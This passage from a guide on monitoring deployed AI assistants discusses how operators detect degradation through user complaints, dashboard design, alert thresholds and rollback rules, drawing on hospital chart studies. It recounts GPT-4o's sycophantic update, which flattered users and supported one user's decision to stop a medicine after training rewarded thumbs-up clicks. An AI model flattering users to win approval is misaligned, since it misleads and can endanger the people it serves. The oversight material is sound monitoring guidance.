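OpenAI missed the change in GPT-4o even though the faulty version went to everyone, so dilution can't explain the miss. The company finished the rollout on 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic and flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), one user reported on Reddit that it had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine.

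According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's standard evaluations generally looked good before the launch. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and the group seemed to like it. Some expert testers had noted that the model "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI decided that the users' reactions outweighed the testers' unease.

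The company changed its mind after watching usage and feedback for two days following the rollout. Late on Sunday 27 April it edited the system prompt to soften the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test would not have helped, because more users would have made the result more precise without making it a better measure of honesty. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the signals rewarded in training, and the A/B test relied partly on the same clicks. A model trained to get thumbs-up will do well on a test that counts them.

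OpenAI's two posts differ slightly on the cause. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In the later post, it gives an early assessment that several changes, each of which had looked good alone, may have caused the problem in combination.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would block a launch over behaviour problems even when the numbers look good, and would give more weight to hands-on testing. How much weight testers deserve depends on how often they had the same feeling about updates that turned out fine, which OpenAI doesn't report.

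### User reports as a detection channel

User complaints played a large part in exposing all of these problems, and this seems to be common. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services, and automated monitors reported the rest. Users were often the ones who reported bad model outputs.

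The human reports were also a little more reliable. In the generative AI services, 6.6% of them were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of the monitors' alerts. But the human reports include those from Microsoft's own engineers, and the figure covers only incidents on file, so it is weak evidence about the typical user complaint. Nearly half of the AI services were also still in development or preview, when monitoring tends to be limited. Engineers resolved incidents faster when monitors reported them, partly because the alerts often included a link to repair instructions.

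Simply counting complaints doesn't avoid the dilution problem. Suppose the shop has 50,000 conversations a day and one bad conversation in 100 leads to a complaint. At a failure rate of 5%, it gets 25 complaints on an average day, give or take five. If 0.8% of conversations go to faulty servers, the average rises to 25.8, which nobody would notice. If 16% do, it rises to 41, more than three standard deviations above normal. Anthropic saw this pattern in August, when reports were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints early in the month and then spiked on the 29th.

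Complaints are useful for their content. If the shop normally gets no complaints about Thai words in its answers, three in one day are enough reason to investigate. Operators can then turn the symptom into an indicator and search the logs for it.

Users can correctly notice a problem but misidentify it. In autumn 2025, complaints grew about Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, although neither the team's own use nor its main product metrics showed a problem. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), OpenAI assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full time, and they found no single large cause. Users had said that tasks were taking longer, while the charts showed that response times had improved. In a few of the reported sessions, the agent was retrying tasks with ever longer time limits, which a chart of response times doesn't show. Users had also begun connecting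 more tools to the agent, which may have made its tasks harder and caused some of the decline.

The investigation also missed a fault in the Codex program. The developer johnzfitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, dates it to a release on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. He reported the cause, with a way to reproduce it, on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI fixed the fault the next day, more than three months after the release.

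Complaints also aren't independent of each other, because one popular post can prompt hundreds of people to report a decline they would otherwise have ignored. And they come only from people, so problems in automated software can take longer to be reported. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a person at the keyboard notices a bad answer at once, while in an automated pipeline it may only become apparent several tasks later.

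### Finding the cause with slices and release marks

The Codex team's most useful tool was an improved feedback command that linked each complaint to the hardware that had produced the answer. Engineers also ran evaluations on every type of hardware and modelled which features of a request correlated with users leaving. Some older machines did slightly worse on both measures, and OpenAI removed them. A separate bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in less than 0.25% of sessions. This would hardly have changed a product-wide average, but engineers found the bug through users' examples because the symptom was so odd.

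A slice can also point to a cause in the training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a slow drift in which successive models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. After users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, a safety researcher who had noticed a few of these mentions asked colleagues to count them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch. That didn't seem alarming, and the team traced the cause only months later, when it broke the count down by the personality users had chosen. The "Nerdy" setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions, or 78 times as many per response as the rest of the traffic.

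Training for that setting had rewarded creature metaphors. Removing the setting in March 2026 wasn't enough, because the metaphors had already spread to answers generated without it, and GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. Slicing had shown where the drift was strongest, but not its full extent.

Complaints spiked on 29 August 2025, the day of Anthropic's load-balancing change, but nobody connected the two at first because the change was routine. A release mark on the complaint chart would have shown that they happened on the same day, which might have saved the company some time.

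In a large service, however, the marks crowd the chart. The Codex team removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn a function on or off, and reviewed over 100 code changes to a single component. If a company makes ten changes a day, every spike has a change marked near it that might have caused it. A mark is more useful if it records which slice the change affected. For the load-balancing change, engineers could have checked whether the complaints came mainly from users of Sonnet 4. A gradual rollout is even better, because engineers can compare users with and without the change on the same day.

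### What companies don't publish

These cases can't show how often monitoring fails. Suppose a company introduces 100 faults in a year, its monitoring catches 95 before most users notice, and users discover three of the other five. The company might publish reports about those three but not the 95, and it couldn't report the two that nobody noticed. A reader would conclude that the monitoring never works, although it caught 95% of the faults.

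The reports are also the companies' own versions of events. Anthropic states in both of its accounts that it never degrades its models on purpose, but outsiders cannot check this. Some users suspected that it had cleared old reasoning to save money rather than to make sessions resume faster. InfoQ mentions a user who claimed that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user's workaround improved the answers, which InfoQ takes as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the workaround changed several things at once, so the improvement is weak evidence for any single cause.

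Status pages give even less detail. The first notice in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), posted on 27 October, listed three affected services but gave no cause. "Degraded performance" on a status page can mean slow answers as well as bad ones.

Two days later OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in ChatGPT's free version, although its own tests had shown a drop in quality. Infobae reports that the new version flattered less and gave shorter answers but made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six of OpenAI's measures. OpenAI published the results with the release, but showed the factual error rates only in a chart, without numbers. On its test of mental-health conversations, the score fell from 51.7 to 48.7, with a standard error of about one point for the new version. If the old score is equally uncertain, the fall is 2.2 standard errors of the difference,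 just enough to be statistically significant.

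## How operators read trends and colours

Good indicators and bands achieve little if operators overlook them. The most careful experiments on how display design affects what people notice come from hospitals. Nurses plot a patient's heart rate, temperature and other vital signs on an observation chart, often over coloured bands that mark how far a value is from normal. These charts are laid out much like an AI health dashboard, although nurses fill them in by hand.

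### How much the design of a chart matters

In 2005, Chatterjee, Moon and colleagues reported that how well staff at a British hospital detected deterioration depended on which of five charts they used. For one vital sign, the detection rate was as low as 0%. After the hospital introduced a redesigned chart, all detection rates were above 90%, according to *Detecting abnormal vital signs on six observation charts* (Horswill, Preece and colleagues, 2010).

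Horswill and colleagues ran their own comparison with 44 novices and 45 doctors and nurses, who first had to learn the normal range of each vital sign by heart. Each person then judged 48 charts, each with 13 sets of readings. Half of the charts contained one abnormal value and the other half none, so somebody who always answered "normal" would have been wrong 50% of the time. (Preece, Hill and colleagues (2012), in *Supporting the detection of patient deterioration*, give 46 novices for the same experiment, apparently counting two whom the analysis left out.)

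Participants were wrong 32.6% of the time with the worst design, a plain table of numbers, and 9.8% of the time with the best, which was the research team's own. The team's chart gave every vital sign a separate graph, put the most critical signs near the top and used denser colours for values further from normal. Error rates were about 24% on two existing charts with coloured bands, which an earlier review had rated as well designed. The doctors and nurses were no more accurate than the novices on any chart, though they were faster on the two without colour.

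Years of using a chart don't make up for its faults either. Christofidis (2015), in *Resolving contentious hospital observation chart design decisions using a behavioural experimental approach*, tested 101 doctors and nurses on a new chart and on whichever of two older types they were used to. Those used to the uncoloured type made 5.4 times as many errors on it as on the new chart, while those used to the coloured type made 1.6 times as many.

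An overall error rate can hide the mistakes that matter most. *'Errors' and omissions in paper-based early warning scores*, an analysis of ward records, found a much higher error rate among readings that should have changed a patient's care than among all readings, because most readings are normal and easy to score. The same would happen on a dashboard. If an operator checks 1,000 indicator values, 20 of which point to a real fault, and misses ten of those 20 but reads the rest correctly, the error rate is only 1% even though half the faults went unnoticed.

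### Separating the plotted values from the colour

The six charts differed in so many ways that the experiment can't show which feature produced the results. The two uncoloured charts offer the closest comparison between graphs and numbers. People made about as many errors on the chart with graphs as on the table of numbers, but they read it faster. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the chart with graphs plotted only three of the vital signs and drew blood pressure and heart rate on top of each other.

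Christofidis therefore built eight charts that varied one feature at a time and tested them on 188 novices, who judged 64 charts each. Half of the participants also saw severity scores that somebody had already worked out from the readings. These are the gains from two of the features, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Change | Time saved, no scores shown | Fewer errors, no scores shown | Time saved, scores shown |
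|---|---|---|---|
| Dots instead of written numbers | 2.2 s (1.8 to 2.7) | 2.6 points (1.2 to 3.9) | 0.4 s (0.1 to 0.7) |
| Coloured bands instead of a separate table of limits | 3.9 s (3.4 to 4.5) | 2.2 points (0.8 to 3.7) | 0.7 s (0.3 to 1.1) |

When the chart showed the scores, neither colour nor dots had a significant effect on errors. They seem to help most when readers have to judge for themselves.

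The dots and the written numbers both showed the trend, because the numbers stood at the same height on the graph as the dots. The dots probably worked better because there was less to read, so their advantage doesn't prove that trends help. The coloured bands also changed two things at once, adding colour and moving the limits from a table onto the graph. A thin line at each limit might have achieved part of the same gain, but Christofidis didn't test one.

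A bigger limitation for anyone interested in drift is that each abnormal case in these experiments contained exactly one value outside the normal range. If a real patient's readings had stayed abnormal for longer, the researchers moved the extra values back inside the range. This made the cases comparable, but it also removed the kind of sustained change that an AI operator is looking for. The results show that design helps people find a single outlying point, but not that it helps them notice a slope sooner.

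In another experiment, Christofidis tested whether two vital signs should share a graph. Many clinicians like to plot heart rate and blood pressure together because the lines cross when the heart rate rises above the systolic pressure, a danger sign that some hospitals teach. The 154 participants, including 41 nurses trained in that sign, were faster and more accurate with separate graphs, and the shared graph gave no advantage even when the sign could appear. Coloured bands helped only on the separate graphs.

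Most health professionals in an earlier survey said they preferred the shared graph and found deterioration easier to spot on it. Asking operators which dashboard they like is therefore a poor way to choose one. A team that wants to see whether response time and failure rate move together should probably stack two small charts with their dates aligned, rather than draw both lines on the same axes.

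### Trends and current values in the operating theatre

*Healthcare information systems* describes a heart surgery unit that replaced four separate monitors with one integrated system, which displayed blood pressure as a number by default. When a surgeon lifts the heart to feel its vessels, the pressure can fall within moments, and the surgeon relies on the anaesthetist to call out the correct value. Anaesthetists could easily follow the fall on the old system's moving waveform, but the new system's number changed too slowly. The problem was partly the slow updating rather than the use of a number. A dashboard that shows a seven-day average in large digits is also slow to reflect a sudden change.

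*Informative graphing of continuous safety variables relative to normal reference limits* reviews similar comparisons and reports that graphs, with or without numbers, made readers faster and more accurate in several clinical settings. In one study of blood pressure measured at home, the format affected which medicines patients took. The review found no definite evidence of an effect on deaths.

Some of this research doesn't involve trends. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* describes an early study that gave anaesthetists a patient's readings as numbers, as bars or as a polygon. All three formats show only current readings, so the study can't show what the patient's history adds. There is decent evidence for putting a graph beside the number, but less for the narrower claim that a trend line helps people catch slow drift.

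### What a colour boundary does to judgement

Colour also affects what people decide to do about a value once they notice it. Most of the evidence comes from risk matrices, grids that plot likelihood against impact, often with green, amber and red cells.

Proto, Recchia and colleagues (2023; conclusions reproduced in the blog post *Color and Risk Evaluation*) ran randomised experiments in which people chose how to reduce risks. Participants tended to favour a reduction that moved the risk into another colour, even if it wasn't the better option. The effect didn't appear consistently at different levels of impact, and Proto and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. The Winton Centre at Cambridge, which did the research, adds that highly numerate people were the most likely to show the bias. This is a problem for AI teams because they employ many highly numerate people.

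Suppose the shop has time for one repair. It could lower the failure rate in its German conversations from 7.2% to 6.8%, which would turn the light green, or in its French ones from 9.8% to 7.2%, which would leave it amber. With 10,000 conversations a day in each language, the German repair would spare 40 customers from a wrong answer each day, and the French repair would spare 260. An operator who goes by the colours might well choose the German one. This preference for crossing the boundary has much the same effect on choices as seeing 6.8% and 7.2% as further apart than they are, though the experiments don't directly measure whether people see them that way.

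For less numerate readers, colour may do more good than harm. In *Examining the Impact of a Novel Blood Glucose Monitor*, people with diabetes decided whether to act on high readings. Among the 31 least numerate, 18 said they would act when the meter showed the reading in colour, compared with 13 when it didn't. Among the most numerate, colour made no difference. These results are compatible with the matrix experiments because the glucose study is about noticing that a value is high, while the matrix experiments are about choosing between improvements. A sensible compromise is to use colour to draw attention and numbers to set priorities.

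Leeds University Business School's *Using categories to communicate risk information* reports that red warnings caused high concern and a strong intention to act, regardless of the information that came with them. Operators may therefore respond fully to a red light even when it is labelled "probably a false alarm". The evidence that red impairs thinking is weaker. *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion*, a review of experiments, examined the best-known claim of this kind, that briefly seeing red lowers test performance, and found that 28 of 50 results were null and seven were mixed.

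### Keeping colour for trouble, and adding a second cue

Designers of industrial control rooms often recommend a muted background, with strong colours only for abnormal states. They reason that one red light is easier to find among 19 pale ones than among 19 bright green ones. The winning hospital chart used denser colours in a similar way, but Horswill and colleagues tested the chart as a whole, so the rule has only indirect support. If a dashboard draws normal indicators in grey, it needs a different mark for missing data, such as diagonal stripes or the words "no data".

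It is best not to use both amber and yellow. Most people in the Leeds studies understood that yellow, amber and red stand for rising risk, but a notable minority mixed up amber and yellow.

Colour can't be the only cue, because roughly one man in 12 of northern European descent has difficulty telling red from green. In a team of ten such men, the chance that at least one is affected is 1 − (11/12)¹⁰, or 58%. The usual colours make this worse, because the standard web colours "green" and "red" have a contrast ratio of only 1.3 to 1, compared with 21 to 1 for black on white, so they look nearly the same on a greyscale printout. A darker red and a paler green would help, as would a different shape for each state or a label such as "red".

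Words may also change how strongly people react. *Transparent Risks* reports three experiments about a hypothetical wildfire, in which people were more likely to evacuate when they read a description of the risk than when they saw it on a map. This doesn't mean that words lead to better decisions, because people can also evacuate needlessly. But an operator will probably take "failure rate 6.6%, up from 4.7% a week ago" more seriously than a slight rise in a trend line.

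### Axes, scales and uncertainty

The same climb can look trivial or alarming depending on the vertical axis. In the shop's bad week, the failure rate rose from 5.0 to 7.4%. This is how it would look on a chart 200 pixels high, next to the range in which 95% of ordinary days fall:

| Vertical axis | Height of the week's climb | Height of ordinary daily noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100% | 5 pixels | 5 pixels |
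| 0 to 12% | 40 pixels | 45 pixels |
| 4 to 8% | 120 pixels | 135 pixels |

Nobody would see the climb on the first axis, and an ordinary week looks like a crisis on the last. Many charting tools fit the axis to the data automatically, which stretches a quiet week and a terrible one to the same height. The shop would do better to fix the axis at 0 to 12%, so that the amber and red boundaries are always in view and the same rate of change looks equally steep every week. Separating the climb from the noise takes a moving average or a control limit, because changing the axis stretches both equally.

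Simple labelling faults are common even on safety-critical charts. *Design errors in vital sign charts used in consultant-led maternity units* examined 120 British charts and found that 36 had at least one design error. Poor use of colour and badly labelled axes were among the most common errors.

Logarithmic scales need particular care because equal distances on them stand for equal ratios, so a rise in cost per task from €0.10 to €0.20 looks as large as one from €1 to €2. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales but only 56% correctly interpreted those with logarithmic scales. The paper's own two online experiments, with 2,699 participants in total, varied the labels and shape of risk matrices. When each level stood for a likelihood five times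 as high as the last, people understood the matrix better with the labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 than with the labels 1 to 5. On a dashboard, that means printing the actual costs along the axis instead of their logarithms or a severity level from 1 to 5.

Uncertainty usually appears as a pale band around the line. For a rate of 6.8% from 1,000 graded conversations, the band runs from 5.2 to 8.4%, so the true rate could easily be amber although the light is green. Pale shading may be the wrong way to show this uncertainty. Participants in *Transparent Risks* were least likely to evacuate when the map showed risk with transparency, and *Transparent Risks Revisited* (2025) offers evidence that people read darker shades as more dangerous. Neither study tested trend lines, but an operator might similarly dismiss the faint upper edge of a band. Thin lines along the band's edges would avoid this.

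### Two green lights

Suppose the shop now grades 4,000 conversations a day from its website and another 4,000 from its app. Green ends at 7% for both.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website failure rate | 6.9% | 6.1% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 6.6% |
| App failure rate | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.0% | 5.9% | 5.6% | 6.5% | 6.6% |

An operator with only the lights sees two greens all week and has no reason to prefer either. Showing today's value doesn't help, because it is 6.6% for both.

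With only the lines, the operator can see that the app is getting worse and the website isn't. A straight line fitted to the app's values rises by 0.29 points a day (95% range 0.15 to 0.42), so chance is an unlikely explanation. But without the bands, the operator can't tell whether 6.6% is close to a limit, and might even worry more about the website, which had the higher average.

When the lines are drawn over the bands, the operator can see that both indicators are 0.4 points from amber but only the app's is moving towards it. If the climb continues, the app's underlying rate will cross the boundary in one to three days, so the operator should look at the app first.

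It helps to print the distance from the amber threshold next to the light, for example "0.4 points below amber, rising 0.3 a day". The standard error of a day's value is about 0.4 points, so the website has roughly one chance in seven of turning amber tomorrow even if nothing changes. An operator who waits for the first amber light could therefore investigate the wrong one. Printing the distance should also reduce the influence of the colour boundary, since 6.8% and 7.2% would appear as 0.2 points below and 0.2 points above. No experiment described here tested that effect, but printing the distance takes only a few characters.

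### What carries over to AI dashboards

None of these experiments involved an AI system. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) count effective visualisations, warnings and information about uncertainty among the technical factors in human oversight. They also acknowledge that researchers don't yet understand under what conditions such oversight works.

The findings about eyesight and clutter should also apply to operators, because they see the same way nurses do. The error rates won't apply, because participants in the hospital experiments worked in a quiet room and saw an abnormal value on every second chart, whereas an operator may see only normal readings for weeks between faults.

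A team can run a small version of the hospital experiment on its own dashboard. It takes 48 past weeks, half of them with a known fault, and draws each in both the old and the new design. Five operators each judge every week once, seeing half the weeks in each design, with the assignment and order shuffled. That gives 120 judgements per design. If the error rate falls from 30% to 10%, the drop is four times its standard error, so the test would detect it. A gain of two or three points, like those from dots or coloured bands, would be too small to detect. The weeks should include slow climbs, which the hospital experiments left out, as well as sudden jumps.

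## When operators intervene

An operator who notices a change on the dashboard has to decide whether to act on it. Waiting lets a real fault harm more customers, while acting on a false alert wastes time and can make a healthy system worse.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose the shop's assistant really gets worse on one day in 100. The shop's monitoring raises an alert on 90% of those days (its *sensitivity*) but also on 5% of normal days. Over 10,000 days, that gives:

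| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real degradation | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Normal day | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alerts are true, or 15%. In general,

share of true alerts = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of days with real degradation, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate. False alerts dominate because normal days outnumber bad ones by 99 to one. In a year the shop gets about 21 alerts, and three of them are real.

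A more sensitive detector would hardly change this:

| Change to the example | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Sensitivity of 100% | 17% |
| False-alarm rate of 1% | 48% |
| Real degradation on one day in ten | 67% |

A dashboard of good indicators can still have a false-alarm rate of 5% a day, because their rare false alarms add up. Some detectors do far worse, as Singh found with the population stability index on small batches. Other fields have the same problem. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, cite air traffic control systems in which well over half of the conflict alarms may be false.

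The easiest remedy is to check each alert with a second test. If the shop grades another 1,000 of the same day's conversations after each alert, and the second test has the same error rates as the first, true alerts make up 77% of those it confirms, up from 15% of all alerts. This works only if the two tests' errors are independent. If a model judge raises a false alert because it has become too strict, the same judge will wrongly confirm it.

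### Compliance, reliance and the "cry wolf" effect

The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished *compliance* with an alarm system, which means acting when there is an alert, from *reliance* on it, which means getting on with other work when there isn't one. The shop's operator can get both wrong at once by dismissing the alerts and never reading a failed conversation on days without them.

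A lower alert threshold catches more faults but raises more false alarms. Operators then have good reason to relax when there is no alert but less reason to respond when there is one, so their reliance on the system goes up and their compliance with its alerts goes down. After many false alarms, they respond late or not at all, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran four laboratory experiments on how people respond to unreliable alarms. Some participants acted on nearly every alarm, some ignored nearly all of them, and others acted on roughly the share they believed to be true. In one experiment, the proportion who acted on nearly every alarm rose from 8% to 90% as the share of true alarms rose from 50% to 90%. When fewer than 40% of alarms were true, many more participants ignored nearly all of them.

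Matching responses to the share of true alarms seems sensible but works badly. If a share q of alarms is true and the operator acts on a random share q of them, the operator will be wrong in

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

of cases. With q = 70%, that is 42%, while somebody who acts on every alarm is wrong only 30% of the time. At the shop, where 15% of alerts are true, an operator who investigated a random 15% of them would look at three alerts a year and probably miss all three real faults.

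The shop's operator can easily investigate all 21 alerts. But if the same team ran 50 assistants with the same monitoring, it would get about three alerts a day, most of them false, and would be much more tempted to skip some.

Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, point out that recent research had not confirmed many theories' claim that false alarms reduce compliance by reducing trust. A team therefore shouldn't expect much from urging operators to trust their alerts. Raising the share of alerts that are true is a better-supported remedy.

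### Does an amber level improve decisions?

An amber light could reduce the "cry wolf" effect by separating doubtful alerts from nearly certain ones. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested an early version of this kind of graded alarm. Participants did a tracking task while watching a display of four numbers for a signal, and a simulated monitoring system indicated how likely a signal was. Graded alarms could help people divide their attention and didn't necessarily add to their workload. But the experiment had only four participants.

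Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, ran a larger test with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants calculated and placed orders for chemicals. At the same time, an alarm system judged a new container of the finished product every eight seconds, and participants decided whether to repair that container. They earned 1.5 points for a correct order and lost two for a wrong decision about a container.

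Both versions of the alarm system raised 68 alerts per 100 containers. One showed every alert in red, while the other showed the 16 most certain in red and the remaining 52 in amber. Half of the participants could also check the container before deciding.

| Alert | Share true | Acted on, no check possible | Acted on without checking, check possible | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, single-level system | 43% | 70% | 1% | 92% |
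| Red, graded system | 88% | 99% | 63% | 37% |
| Amber, graded system | 29% | 31% | 1% | 92% |

When participants couldn't check, those with the graded system made fewer wrong decisions, but both groups made similarly few when checking was possible. Users of the graded system also placed more correct orders in both conditions, probably because they spent less time on alerts.

A rough estimate from the response rates suggests that the gain came from fewer needless repairs. If people chose at random among alerts of the same colour, they would have made about 36 wrong decisions per 100 containers with the single-level system and 24 with the graded one. Needless repairs would have fallen from 27 to 13, but missed faults would have risen slightly, from 9 to between 10 and 11.

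A follow-up points the same way. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, gave 44 students the same two tasks, without the option to check, and added a version with four states. It divided the doubtful alerts into amber, which were true half the time, and yellow, which were true 18% of the time. These are the alerts the students acted on:

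| System | Red | Amber | Yellow | All alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two states (green, red) | 38 of 68 | | | 38 of 68 |
| Three states | 16 of 16 | | 12 of 52 | 28 of 68 |
| Four states | 16 of 16 | 12 of 18 | 1 of 34 | 29 of 68 |

Wrong decisions fell with each added state, but only because students made fewer needless repairs. The number of missed faults didn't differ significantly. With four states, students treated yellow almost exactly like green, so they may have used the system as a stricter two-state alarm.

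Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested this in *Do we really need more stages?* by adding such a stricter alarm to the comparison. Both the stricter alarm and the four-state system helped people tell true alerts from false ones better than the original alarm did, but the three-state system did not. People also missed the fewest faults with the stricter alarm, even though the alarm itself missed more of them.

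The previous experiment's numbers help explain this. Of about 30 faults per 100 containers, the original alarm misses one and the stricter alarm misses six or seven. But if people ignore 44% of the original alarm's warnings, as the students did, they miss another 13 faults. People take the stricter alarm more seriously because it is right 69% of the time.

There is also evidence against graded alarms. In four experiments with a cockpit display of nearby aircraft, Colcombe found that a low alert threshold made people worse at their other tasks, and that a third alert level didn't offset this.

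Overall, an amber level mostly saved people needless work. None of these experiments showed clearly that it helped them catch more faults, and a stricter red alarm did at least as well. In all three Berlin experiments, though, about 30% of containers were faulty, and real faults at the shop are much rarer. Suppose the shop keeps its 21 alerts a year and makes only the strongest ones red, so that a normal day turns red once in 1,000 days. If the daily values on good and bad days follow bell curves of equal width, the shop gets:

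| Colour | Alerts a year | Share true | Real faults a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 82% | 1.6 |
| Amber | 19 | 9% | 1.7 |

Most students treated yellow like green. An operator who treated amber the same way would miss half of the real faults, so amber at the shop should trigger a check. The first Berlin experiment suggests people will make that check if it is easy.

The experiments also used amber for alerts that were less *likely* to be true. On many AI dashboards, amber instead means that a value is moderately bad. A failure rate of 7.5% from 50,000 graded conversations is certainly amber, so checking it again would achieve nothing.

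### What practitioners say about alerts

Experiments with students can't show how AI teams handle alerts at work. In Naveed and colleagues' survey of 91 practitioners, about a third answered an open question on the difficulties of monitoring. Extra work and cost, a category that includes alert fatigue from false alarms, made up 40% of the difficulties they named. Setup, including the choice of alert thresholds, made up another 31%. One respondent mentioned "dealing with noisy alerts" and keeping dashboards useful but not overwhelming.

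Thresholds were especially hard to set for specialised applications, because ready-made monitors often didn't fit. Naveed and colleagues didn't count alert fatigue separately or ask what share of alerts was false, so the survey has no figure to compare with the 15% in the shop's example.

Of the respondents, 16% estimated that they took less than a day to find and fix a problem, 44% one to two days, 23% three to five days, and 16% a week or more. If the shop's failure rate rose by half a percentage point a day, it would climb from 5% to the 8% limit in six days, so teams that take a week or more would fix the problem too late.

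Machine-learning engineers made similar complaints in 2022, when Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 of them. They described keeping models running as manual, repetitive teamwork. According to Naveed and colleagues' summary of the study, the main difficulties included investigating alerts, tracking data quality and debugging rare errors.

### When a correction makes things worse

Operators can also respond too eagerly. Suppose the shop wants its assistant to pass 10% of conversations to human staff, the most they can handle. The share varies by chance by about one percentage point from day to day. Every evening, an operator adjusts the assistant's confidence threshold to fully cancel that day's deviation.

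| Day | Chance deviation | Left alone | Corrected every evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +1 | 11% | 11% |
| Tuesday | −1 | 9% | 8% |
| Wednesday | +2 | 12% | 13% |
| Thursday | 0 | 10% | 8% |
| Friday | −1 | 9% | 9% |

Monday's 11% was chance, so lowering the setting by a point only moves its average to 9%. In symbols, if eₜ is the chance deviation on day t, the evening's correction leaves the setting off target by −eₜ. The next day's deviation is then

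eₜ₊₁ − eₜ

and if the deviations are independent with variance σ², its variance is σ² + σ² = 2σ². The corrections double the variance, so typical deviations become 41% larger.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated this by dropping marbles through a funnel onto a target. The marbles landed in a small cluster when he left the funnel alone, but scattered more widely when he moved it after each drop to compensate for the last miss. When he instead placed the funnel over the spot where the last marble had landed, the marbles wandered further and further from the target.

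A smaller correction adds much less variance. If the operator cancels only a share g of each deviation, the variance becomes 2σ²/(2 − g). With g = 0.2, it increases by 11%, and the adjustments still offset 89% of a lasting change within ten days.

Prompt changes are riskier, because nobody can adjust them by an exact amount. Suppose the shop rewrites its prompt whenever the daily failure rate exceeds 6%. If the true rate is 5%, the daily rate will exceed 6% by chance on about 27 days a year. Even if the new wording makes no difference, the next day's rate will be below 6% about 93% of the time, so nearly every rewrite will seem to have worked.

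Some rewrites help and others do harm. If each one moves the true failure rate up or down at random by about 0.3 points, and the shop keeps them all, the rate after 27 rewrites will typically be 0.3 × √27, or about 1.6 points, away from where it started. The shop would have created real drift by reacting to noise. Careful testing reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, as Anthropic's length limit in Claude Code showed.

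Retraining can go wrong in a similar way. If a strike lasts a week and the shop retrains on that week's conversations, the new model may go live just as normal questions return. Its failure rate rises, somebody retrains it again, and the model stays a week behind.

It's safer to wait for a signal that noise rarely produces, such as a moving average beyond its control limit, and then change one thing at a time. Before the change goes live, the shop can run the old and new versions on the same conversations and compare their failure rates, which is a much better test than comparing a bad day with the ordinary day after it.

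### An action for each band

Operators need to know in advance what each colour allows them to do. In the NIST workshops, Rao and colleagues recorded a participant's complaint that the plan for handling a detected anomaly was unclear. Another participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Participants also wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction.

No study described here compares different sets of rules for this. The shop could begin with something like this:

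| Action | When | Cost | Reversibility | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Any amber light, or grey for a day | An hour or two of work | Nothing to reverse | Operator on duty |
| Hold releases | Amber, until somebody has found the cause | Delays improvements, including repairs | Immediate | Operator on duty |
| Route traffic away | Confirmed amber, or red in one slice | Staff time or a dearer model | Minutes, if the first system still works | Operator, within an agreed budget |
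| Roll back | Red, and the trouble began with a release | Loses the release's improvements | Usually quick, but refunds already paid stay paid | Operator, who informs the developers |
| Restrict | Red, with harm limited to one function | Slower service, for example if staff approve all refunds | Minutes | Operator at once; product owner within a day |
| Stop | A breached hard limit, or red with no safe alternative | Customers wait or leave | Easy to restart, hard to win customers back | Any operator; a manager decides on the restart |

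Green needs no action, although a line climbing towards amber is worth checking. The operator can skip steps when the harm is severe. For example, if the agent is paying refunds to the wrong customers, the shop should first take away its ability to make payments and then investigate.

Operators need less certainty to take cheaper actions. Under the shop's earlier cost rule, €2,000 of extra staff time is worthwhile if the alert has more than a 10% chance of being true. By the same rule, the chance must exceed 0.5% for a €100 investigation and 60% for switching the assistant off, which costs €12,000. A first alert has a 15% chance of being true, which justifies the investigation and perhaps the extra staff. Switching off is justified only after the second sample, which raises the chance to 77%.

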